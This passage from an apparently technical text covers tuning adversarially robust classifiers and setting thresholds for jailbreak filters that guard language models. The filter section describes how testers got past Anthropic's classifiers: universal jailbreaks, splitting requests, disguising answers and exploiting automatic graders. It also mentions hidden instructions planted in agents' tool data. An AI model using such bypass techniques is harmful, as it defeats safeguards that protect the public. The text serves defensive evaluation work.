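The remedy is to save the network after each epoch, test each saved version on attacked held-out images, and keep the one with the highest robust accuracy. This is validation under simulated attack with the stopping epoch as the hyperparameter. It adds little computation, because one training run produces all the candidates. With 50,000 training images and 1,000 validation images, the validation attacks take about 2% as much computation as the training attacks if both use the same number of steps.

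Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the best epochs in the table, which makes the results slightly too favourable. To check this, they set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose when to stop training a smaller network. Its robust accuracy on the test images was 53.1%, close to the 53.3% of the best epoch.

Stopping early also changed the comparison between training methods. With the same attack and network design as the TRADES paper, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of its apparent advantage over earlier results had come from stopping early.

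They also tried other ways to prevent overfitting, including penalties on the weights, hiding part of each image, and blending pairs of images. When training ran to the end, none of these did better than early stopping. The only large improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labelled, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Later work also suggests that more data can reduce the problem. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated images performed best at around epoch 87 of 400. With 20 million generated images, they performed best at the end of training. Early stopping then made little difference, but training for too few epochs became a problem. A designer who adds data should therefore choose the stopping epoch again.

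Choosing the epoch by robust accuracy alone amounts to using a very large λ. A designer who also records clean accuracy can choose the epoch by A + λS without more training.

### Ordinary settings with large effects

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the training settings in 21 earlier papers. Weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and training lasted 30 to 300 epochs. Few of the papers stopped training early. Pang and colleagues then varied these settings on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with a 10-step PGD attack and, in many of the experiments, with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks.

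In several comparisons, clean accuracy favoured the less secure network:

| Network | Setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Weight decay 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% |
| Large | Weight decay 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% |
| Large | Batch size 512 | 86.29% | 50.17% |
| Large | Batch size 128 | 86.07% | 56.60% |
| Small | Adam optimiser | 83.20% | 48.87% |
| Small | Gradient descent with momentum | 82.52% | 53.58% |

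The batch-size comparison used the same learning rate for both networks. When Pang and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, robust accuracy at batch size 512 recovered to 55.49%. Varying the batch size alone would have understated the robust accuracy that large batches can reach.

These results are direct evidence that ordinary validation can select a less secure hyperparameter. The Android experiment with Sec-SVM couldn't show this. But a small λ wouldn't always correct the mistake. Under AutoAttack, the networks with weight decays of 0.0002 and 0.0005 had robust accuracies of 48.72% and 52.19%. The first network's clean accuracy was higher by seven images in 10,000, so the designer would choose the second only if λ is above 0.0007/0.0347, or about 0.02. With the λ of 0.01 from the Android experiment, the designer would choose the less secure network.

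Weight decay also affected comparisons between training methods. In one version of TRADES, changing it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.59% to 54.39% and clean accuracy by about one point. Pang and colleagues warn that such differences can be larger than the gains researchers attribute to new methods. They also acknowledge that the best values may not be the best for other datasets.

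### Searching for both kinds of accuracy

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) found that no single group of settings worked well everywhere. They used an automatic search to maximise robustness while keeping the loss of clean accuracy within a fixed limit.

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, carried out a much larger search. They trained networks on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10, usually with a period of ordinary training followed by adversarial training. Their grid had up to nine hyperparameters:

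- the learning rate, momentum and batch size in ordinary training, with two values each
- the same three settings in adversarial training
- the PGD step size, with two values
- the share of training time spent on adversarial training, with five values
- the share of altered images in each adversarial batch, with four values

This gives 2,560 combinations, compared with 320 if both periods of training use the same learning rate, momentum and batch size. Mendes and colleagues also varied the attack budget, the number of attack steps and the training length. In total, they tested 19,208 configurations, which took about 50,000 hours on graphics processors.

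For their automatic searches, they minimised

0.5 × clean error + 0.5 × error under attack

This gives the same ranking as A + λS with λ = 1, which suits a designer who expects attackers to alter half of the inputs.

Mendes and colleagues report that separate settings for the two periods can reduce clean error by up to 80% and error under attack by up to 43%. These are the largest gains over any shared settings, including poor ones. Compared with the best shared settings, the best separate ones reduced clean error by an average of 9% and error under attack by an average of 5%. A 5% reduction would lower an error of 50% to 47.5%. The grid of separate settings contains every shared setting, so its best result can never be worse. It also has eight times as many candidates, so some of this modest gain may be due to chance.

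The networks that benefited most had lower learning rates and smaller batches in adversarial training. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a network already trained on clean images needs only small adjustments. A designer with limited computing time could therefore try a few lower values for adversarial training instead of searching the whole grid.

### Screening with cheaper attacks

To reduce computation, the designer can train every candidate briefly against a weak attack, discard the worst, and use full training and strong attacks only for the rest. Suppose one unit of computation is one gradient for every training image. An epoch takes about 2 units with a one-step attack and 11 with a 10-step attack. Training 40 candidates for 100 epochs with the 10-step attack would take 44,000 units. Screening them for 20 epochs with the one-step attack, then fully training the best eight, would take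 1,600 + 8,800 = 10,400 units.

Mendes and colleagues measured how well results from training with fewer attack steps predicted those from training with a 20-step attack. On ImageNet, the correlation was above 95% even for FGSM, which takes one step. On the other datasets, it was above 80% with 5 or 10 steps, but it fell as low as 53% for FGSM on SVHN. Networks trained with FGSM can suddenly lose almost all their accuracy against stronger attacks, especially when ε is large.

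A high correlation doesn't guarantee that both attacks produce the same winner. Suppose five candidates have robust accuracies of 10%, 20%, 50%, 51% and 52% after low-compute training, and 8%, 18%, 48%, 47% and 46% after full training. The correlation is above 0.99 because the same two candidates score far below the rest both times, but the order of the best three is reversed. The designer should therefore keep several finalists.

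The results of Pang and colleagues allow a rough check of how often a fast attack and a strong one agree on the same trained networks. Among nine combinations of settings for the large network, accuracy under 10-step PGD and under AutoAttack ranked 33 of the 36 pairs in the same order and put the same combination first. Without the 15 pairs that included at least one of two clearly inferior weight decays, the rankings agreed on 18 of 21. For an even larger network, the two attacks put different combinations first, but the one that was best under PGD had an accuracy under AutoAttack only 0.27 points below the best.

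They disagreed more when the hyperparameter changed the training attack itself. In one experiment with the small network, the training attack stopped soon after it had fooled the network:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 steps | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Stops early | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |

In tests with PGD, stopping the attack early appears to reduce accuracy under attack very little, and the designer should prefer it for any λ below about 11. In tests with AutoAttack, it is better only if λ is below about 1.6. A designer who expects attackers to alter 80% of inputs, and therefore uses λ = 4, would choose early stopping if testing with PGD but not if testing with AutoAttack.

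Pang and colleagues found that networks with a small weight decay learn faster at first but overfit sooner, so screening after a few epochs could also favour a weight decay that does worse by the end of training.

An automatic search can learn how far to rely on results from fewer epochs or attack steps. Mendes and colleagues used an existing search method, taKG, which predicts the results of full training from shorter runs, and let it vary the number of attack steps as well as the number of epochs. On SVHN, this found an equally good setting 2.1 times as fast as varying the epochs alone. On ImageNet it was 1.28 times as fast, and on CIFAR-10 it took 22 hours instead of 32. The largest gain came on SVHN, where attacks with few steps were least reliable. Varying only the attack steps worked less well than varying only the epochs.

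### One learning rate, two attackers

The best setting can depend on how the attacker gets information. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame compared a transfer attack with a query attack. The transfer attacker works from substitute networks, as in the limited-knowledge attacks on malware detectors. The query attacker repeatedly changes an image, submits it to the real network and observes the output scores, up to 500 times per image.

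Zimmer and Karame used ordinary training, without altered images, and varied one hyperparameter at a time. For a single network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the learning rate had opposite effects on the two attacks:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
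| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

They attribute this to smoothness, meaning how gradually the slope of the loss changes as the image changes. A low learning rate tends to produce a less smooth network, whose gradients differ from those of the substitutes, so images made to fool the substitutes often don't fool it. But a query attacker can test the real network directly, and a smaller change may be enough to fool a less smooth network.

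If S averages the two attacks in the proportions the designer expects, the network with a learning rate of 0.0001 has a higher S than the default network when more than about 21% of attacks are transfer attacks. λ must still be large enough to offset its 12-point loss in clean accuracy.

Zimmer and Karame then searched for settings that would make a network resist both attacks. They varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.4, weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01, momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 and batch size from 32 to 2,048. A genetic algorithm tried 100 combinations of these settings, making new ones by mixing and altering good ones. It looked for combinations that were undominated on clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies.

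For a single network, the selected settings gave 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Compared with the default learning rate, these settings raised the lower of the two accuracies under attack from 0% to 30% but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. After tuning, five networks trained on separate parts of the data, with their outputs averaged, had the same clean accuracy of 87% but reached 62% under the transfer attack and 44% under the query attack.

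Adversarial training was more effective than tuning. For the single network it gave about 86%, 69% and 68%, although it could take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor per network. Tuning ordinary settings is therefore more useful when a designer lacks the computing time for adversarial training.

The gain against transfer attacks may also depend on the attacker's choices. The ten substitute networks all had default settings. An attacker who guessed that the designer had used a low learning rate could train substitutes the same way, and their gradients might better match those of the designer's network. The designer can check this by training substitutes with each candidate's settings.

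### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some classification problems force a choice between clean and robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data. In their example, one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. The example also has many weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for one class and −η for the other.

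With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who changes every feature by 0.06 can move the weak features' means from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes them look exactly as if they came from the other class. The same change is too small to reverse the strong feature.

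For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs. The strong feature is misleading for 500 of these inputs. Robust accuracy is highest if all 100 errors are among those 500, which is an error rate of 20%. After the attack, the 9,500 inputs with a correct strong feature look like inputs from the other class with a misleading one. The classifier would misclassify 20% of such inputs, so it gets 20% of the 9,500 right, or 1,900. It gets the 500 inputs with a misleading strong feature wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

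If the strong feature is right with probability p, robust accuracy cannot exceed p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate. For p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack. Its A + λS is larger than that of a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and 19% robust accuracy if λ is above about 0.05.

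Tsipras and colleagues also found a conflict on real images, but it depended on the amount of data. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially for handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were more. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller changes could fool the more accurate ones. However, when Pang and colleagues compared adversarially trained designs of similar size, the same design had both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy.

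According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Nakkiran proposed that the loss of accuracy comes from choosing among classifiers that aren't complex enough. Mądry and colleagues had also found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying clean images does. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues still holds, because it covers every possible classifier for their example, but limited complexity may explain part of the loss on real images.

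*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a weaker requirement, probabilistic robustness, which lets the network misclassify an image under a small share of its possible changes. It reports that this reduces the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The weaker requirement makes sense for random disturbances, but an attacker who can search for the harmful changes may still find them.

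Recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the conflict as a theorem about certain distributions, so it may not apply to a particular collection of images or programs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle and lists extra unlabelled data among the ways to improve both kinds of accuracy.

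A designer can improve a poorly tuned classifier without knowing whether a perfect one exists. When Pang and colleagues raised the large network's weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005, its accuracy under PGD rose by about seven points and its clean accuracy by 0.2 points. The designer has to give up one kind of accuracy for the other only when choosing among undominated candidates.

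## Setting thresholds for filters that guard language models

A language model writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons, but a user can sometimes get an answer by disguising the request. Researchers call this a jailbreak. Some developers also add classifiers, used as filters, to block harmful parts of the conversation. An input filter reads the prompt, and an output filter reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

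Filters can also protect agents, which are language models that use tools such as email. An attacker may hide instructions in text that the agent will read. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests a filter that looks for such instructions in the data that tools return.

As with a spam filter, a stricter threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more ordinary requests.

### What A and S measure for a filter

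*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines a filter's benign pass rate as the share of harmless prompts it lets through, and its missed-attack rate as the share of malicious prompts it lets through. The designer can use the benign pass rate as A and one minus the missed-attack rate as S. A filter that refuses 0.1% of harmless prompts and misses 8% of malicious ones then has an A of 0.999 and an S of 0.92. Running cost also matters, because a filter as large as the model it guards could double the cost of each answer.

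For the malware detectors, A was the detection rate on unaltered malware. Here it describes harmless requests, so in the earlier formula for λ, the share q of all requests that are attacks replaces π, and r compares the harm of missing an attack with that of refusing a harmless request:

λ = r · q/(1 − q)

*VLMShield* (2026) reports results at several thresholds for a filter that guards models able to read both images and text. With this filter, a higher threshold is stricter:

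| Threshold | Harmless requests accepted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 10.04% |
| 0.4 | 99.34% | 5.27% |
| 0.5 | 96.33% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 90.46% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 83.84% | 0% |

A threshold of 0.3 maximizes A + λS if λ is below about 0.14, 0.4 does if λ is between 0.14 and 0.57, and 0.5 does if λ is higher. The two strictest thresholds never maximize it, because they make the filter refuse more harmless requests without stopping any more of these attacks.

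If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a λ of 0.57 means that missing one attack does as much harm as refusing about 57,000 harmless requests. That may be reasonable for a filter that blocks requests about chemical weapons, but not for one that blocks insults. Since r and q are both hard to estimate, a designer may prefer to limit clean loss by setting the largest acceptable refusal rate.

### From ordinary traffic to a threshold

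To compare filters at the same refusal rate, the designer can proceed as follows:

1. Collect ordinary conversations that played no part in training, and score them with the filter. If the filter scores an answer repeatedly as the model writes it, keep the highest score, because one score above the threshold stops the answer.
2. Decide what share of ordinary conversations the filter may refuse.
3. Set the threshold so that this share scores above it.
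4. Attack the guarded model and record how many attacks succeed.
5. Repeat these steps for each candidate filter, and choose the one that stops the most attacks at an acceptable running cost.

With 100,000 conversations and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold lies just below the hundredth-highest score.

Suppose a service receives 10 million ordinary requests and 200 attacks a day. The table gives invented results for one filter at four thresholds.

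| Refusal rate | Ordinary requests refused per day | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 88% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 92% | 16 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 96% | 8 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 97% | 6 |

Raising the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1% stops eight more attacks, with 625 more legitimate requests refused for each. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% also stops eight more, but with 5,000 more legitimate requests refused for each. Between 0.5% and 1%, that number rises to 25,000. The 1% rate that researchers often use to compare malware detectors would therefore refuse a very large number of legitimate requests here for each extra attack stopped. Even at 0.1%, only 184 of the 10,184 refused requests are attacks, so the service shouldn't treat everyone it refuses as an attacker.

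An average refusal rate can also hide large differences between kinds of request. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the HERALD filter wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the language model it was built on. It flagged no prompts in a programming set or a mathematics set, but between 2.9% and 6.1% of those in Alpaca, a set of general instructions. At 10 million harmless requests a day, the average rate would mean at least 110,000 wrongful refusals.

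### Anthropic's filters of 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed results for two generations of filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model write example requests and answers for each kind. They then translated and reworded the examples and applied known types of jailbreak to them, so the training data included simulated attacks.

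The constitution also lists harmless subjects, such as school chemistry, and including examples of them improved robustness by more than 40%. A filter that has learned to give harmless chemistry questions low scores can use a stricter threshold without refusing more of them.

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and it is easy to attribute the results of one to the other:

| | Prototype | Later system |
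|---|---|---|
| Restricted content | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | People trying to break it | Automated attacks |
| Attack results | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | Over 95% of attacks blocked |
| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |

A universal jailbreak is a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the prototype that worked on ten questions. About 183 people actively participated and submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused 44% of traffic, which is far too strict for ordinary use, so this result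 is weak evidence of how secure a usable filter would be.

The most successful participants mainly exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that scored points without being especially useful. An estimate of S can therefore reflect weaknesses in the grader as well as in the filter.

For the later system, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters. They kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

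- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT
- at most 5% false positives on single prompts from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more refusals on OR-Bench, a test for needless refusals

The filters reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that this increase was not statistically significant. But if it held for 10 million requests a day, it would mean 38,000 more refusals daily, so a sample of 5,000 is too small to settle whether the increase is acceptable.

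People with chemistry questions would notice the filters more. The later system refused an additional 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat. It wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, whose questions are much harder.

An output filter may also stop an answer too late. In a separate check of 10,000 answers to simulated attacks, the system blocked 96.70%, but 117 answers already contained harmful information when the filter stopped them. Counting these as successful attacks lowers S by about 1.2 percentage points.

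Defences that did well against fixed sets of attacks have failed against adaptive attackers, who change their approach after seeing how a defence responds. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack filters for questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the next two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, which made the task easier than a real attack.

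### The successor of 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the earlier design by splitting up a request or disguising the answer. An output filter that checks answers without their prompts may miss a disguised answer, so they built an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with its prompt.

To reduce computation, they next had a small classifier screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening. This linear classifier uses as its features numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

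Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Running cost, earlier design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
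| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The screening classifier's threshold largely determines how much compute the filter uses. In the two-stage cascade, this classifier uses about a third as much compute per conversation as the larger one and passes on about 10% of the traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per conversation, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of the traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, in line with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. But the larger classifier never sees an attack that the screening classifier misses, so Cunningham and colleagues set the screening threshold in the two-stage cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of their earlier test attacks.

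The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost, because testers found only one vulnerability in the final system. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if vulnerabilities occurred independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison with the two-stage cascade is even less certain, since at its rate testers would find one or none almost half the time. The guarded models, the rewards and half of the questions also changed between tests. The table also leaves out the universal jailbreaks that expert testers outside the reward programme found for the two-stage cascade.

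Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the chemical-weapons filters of 2025. Compared with the researchers' own version of the earlier design, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues count all flagged queries, which may include real attacks.

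Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations, although in the two-stage cascade this applied to the larger classifier alone. On real traffic, the rates were between 0.036% and 0.073%, so refusal rates on public conversations only roughly predict those a service's own users will experience. The researchers measured the final system's rate in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without blocking anything. A designer can use such a trial to correct the threshold before users see any refusals.

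### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid because these requests can closely resemble legitimate questions about computer security.

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of false positives and missed attacks on validation data, rather than fixing a refusal rate. They gave the most weight to false positives on prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. In their main comparison, they report this weighted error rather than a refusal rate on all traffic, so their results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%.

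Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and passes uncertain cases to the language model. When about 8% of cases were passed on, the combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. They acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

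### Which data set the threshold

The published results depend partly on how the researchers separated the data for tuning from the data for testing:

| Work | Data for setting the threshold | Data for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | WildChat, OR-Bench and simulated jailbreaks | Simulated jailbreaks, including types absent from training, and Claude.ai traffic |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Mainly WildChat | Earlier jailbreaks, new human attacks and production traffic |
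| Kramár and colleagues | Short harmless prompts and short attacks | The same kinds, plus long prompts, longer conversations and jailbreaks |
| *AgentRedBench* | A validation split | Separate data, with the threshold fixed |

Sharma and colleagues kept 5,681 attacks of types absent from the training data, but when they describe how they set the thresholds, they don't say whether they left these attacks out of the search. If the search included them, the reported blocking rate may be somewhat too high.

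Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never been used in training. But when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that minimised attack success on those same exchanges. This probably made little difference for the combination of the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well. The human attacks on the final system came later and were not used to choose the weights.

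Kramár and colleagues did not reuse any prompt across the training, validation and test sets. They left long prompts out of training and validation, partly because training on them would have cost over ten times as much. Their test therefore shows whether a threshold chosen on short prompts still works on long ones, where some earlier probes raised too many false alarms.

*AgentRedBench* sets the threshold that maximises F1 on the validation data, so the threshold depends on how common attacks are in that data. Suppose one threshold catches 95% of attacks with 5% false positives, and another catches 85% with 0.1%. If half the validation samples are attacks, the first has the higher F1, 0.95 against 0.92. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the first threshold's F1 falls to 0.04 and the second's to 0.60. A designer who tunes on a balanced set may therefore choose a threshold that is far too strict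 for real traffic.

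## Checking the chosen classifier and the security score

A security score can be too high because the simulated attack was weak, because the designer picked the highest of many uncertain scores, or because real attackers do something the simulation left out. Collecting more validation data helps only with the second problem, so the designer has to test the attack as well as the classifier.

### How a weak attack distorts the choice

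Suppose S is the detection rate at one attack budget. The value that the designer measures is

measured S = true S + shortfall of the attack + sampling error

The true S is the detection rate under the best possible attack within the budget. The shortfall, which can't be negative, is the share of malicious samples that the best attack would get past the classifier but the simulated one doesn't.

The shortfall can depend on the hyperparameters, so it can change the ranking of candidates by S. Take a neural network that computes a score z for each sample, turns it into an output of 1/(1 + e^(−sz)), and flags the sample if the output is above 0.5. For any positive scale s, the output is above 0.5 exactly when z is positive, so s doesn't affect the network's decisions. But it does affect the slope of the output. For a malicious sample with z = 2, the slope is about 0.1 if s = 1 but only 0.00000002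 if s = 10. In the single-precision arithmetic common in neural-network software, the output for s = 10 rounds to exactly 1 and the computed slope is zero. A gradient attack on this output then has no direction to follow, so the sample stays detected.

Weaker regularisation or longer training can increase s by allowing larger weights. Two candidates could therefore make the same decision on every input, and so be equally secure, yet the one with the larger s would get a much higher S. Maximising A + λS would select that one. A large λ makes this worse, because a shortfall of 0.30 adds 0.30 to the total if λ = 1 but only 0.003 if λ = 0.01.

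Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a list of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack they had designed for it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reproduced the 80%, then reduced it to 30% with a stronger attack and the same limit on pixel changes. A network trained adversarially without the encoding kept about 50%. A designer who tested the encoded network only with the weaker attack would have scored it about 30 points above the other network and chosen it, even though it was less secure.

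### How gradients disappear

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference that Athalye and colleagues examined. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, where the slope of the loss is missing or misleading. The team's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

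A gradient can be missing because part of the classifier changes in jumps. If a filter rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 10, then 103 becomes 100, and a tiny increase in the original value doesn't change the result, so the slope is zero. The attack therefore uses the real rounding to compute the network's output, but calculates the slope as if the rounded value rose one for one with the original. This slope is slightly wrong, but good enough if the attack takes more steps.

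Randomness also makes gradients unreliable. One defence switched off some neurons at random each time the network ran, so a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step, its accuracy fell to 0%. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, but averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

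Gradients can also vanish or become too large to use when a defence repeatedly processes the input before classifying it. The attacker can then search over other variables that produce only inputs the processing leaves unchanged.

Designers often treat such components as hyperparameters, for example when they compare levels of image compression or random noise. Each level may hide the gradient to a different degree, so an attack that does not account for the component can produce a smooth but misleading curve of S against the level.

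### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack isn't working properly:

- **A larger budget doesn't help.** An attacker who may change more should succeed more often. If the detection rate levels off well above zero, the search has probably got stuck.
- **An unlimited attack fails.** An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into an image of another class, so robust accuracy should reach 0%.
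- **Transferred attacks beat direct ones.** An attacker with the real network can do anything that an attacker with a substitute can. With thermometer encoding, images made to fool another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%.
- **One step beats many.** An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- **Random search succeeds where the gradient attack fails.** Trying 100,000 random changes within the budget shouldn't find anything that the gradient attack missed.

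The first two signs can mislead with spam and malware, where the designer restricts what the attacker can change. For example, no number of insertions could get the spam email past five-word filter Q, so a detection rate that levels off may be correct. The designer can check by temporarily lifting the restriction. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is faulty.

S can be wrong even when no warning signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences hide gradients without producing these signs. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs may not cover every case.

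### Finding the fault in an attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed automatic checks that also suggest what to repair. Their software reports a problem in any of these cases:

1. The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it.
2. The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input.
3. The attack found a successful change but returned a later, unsuccessful one.
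4. The loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps.
5. The altered sample fools the substitute but not the real classifier.
6. An unlimited attack fails.

They repeated the published evaluations of seven defences, most of which other researchers had already broken, and repaired each attack according to the checks. The table shows robust accuracy for six of the defences. The AutoPGD column gives results for two variants of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The variants use different loss functions.

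| Defence | Main problem with the original attack | Original attack | AutoPGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Gradient vanished | 95% | 99% / 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Loss changed erratically | 67% | 35% / 28% | 9% |
| Random transformations | Loss changed erratically | 32% | 12% / 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| Attack detector | Steps too small | 77% | 3% / 68% | 1% |
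| Deep neural rejection | Steps too small | 75% | 2% / 20% | 3% |

Each result comes from only 100 images, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance. AutoPGD repaired some of the evaluations without human help. But which variant worked depended on the defence, and neither fully dealt with the two erratic defences. A designer who uses an automatic attack should therefore run both variants and count an image as secure only if both fail on it.

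Deep neural rejection uses SVMs with an RBF kernel, so it is a useful example for a designer tuning kernel widths. Far from the training data, the kernel gives all classes almost the same score, which made one AutoPGD variant ineffective.

The third check revealed a mistake in the four most popular attack libraries, whose PGD implementations returned the last altered sample even when an earlier one had succeeded. Pintor and colleagues also checked a published attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware from a program's raw bytes. MalConv still detected 26% of the malware after the attack, but for 12% of the samples the attack had found a successful version and discarded it. Counting those as successes would lower the detection rate to about 14%.

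An attack on Drebin's linear SVM passed the checks. The SVM caught 58% of malware after 5 additions and none after 25. A linear classifier's gradient can't disappear, so the greater danger is an unrealistic list of permitted changes, as the attacks with working apps showed.

Pintor and colleagues also ran AutoPGD on six image networks with published claims of robustness. Unlimited attacks failed on all ten test images for one network and on two to five for each of the others, so the researchers call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures show that the attack could be improved, but not how far a better attack would lower robust accuracy.

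### The same attack in different software

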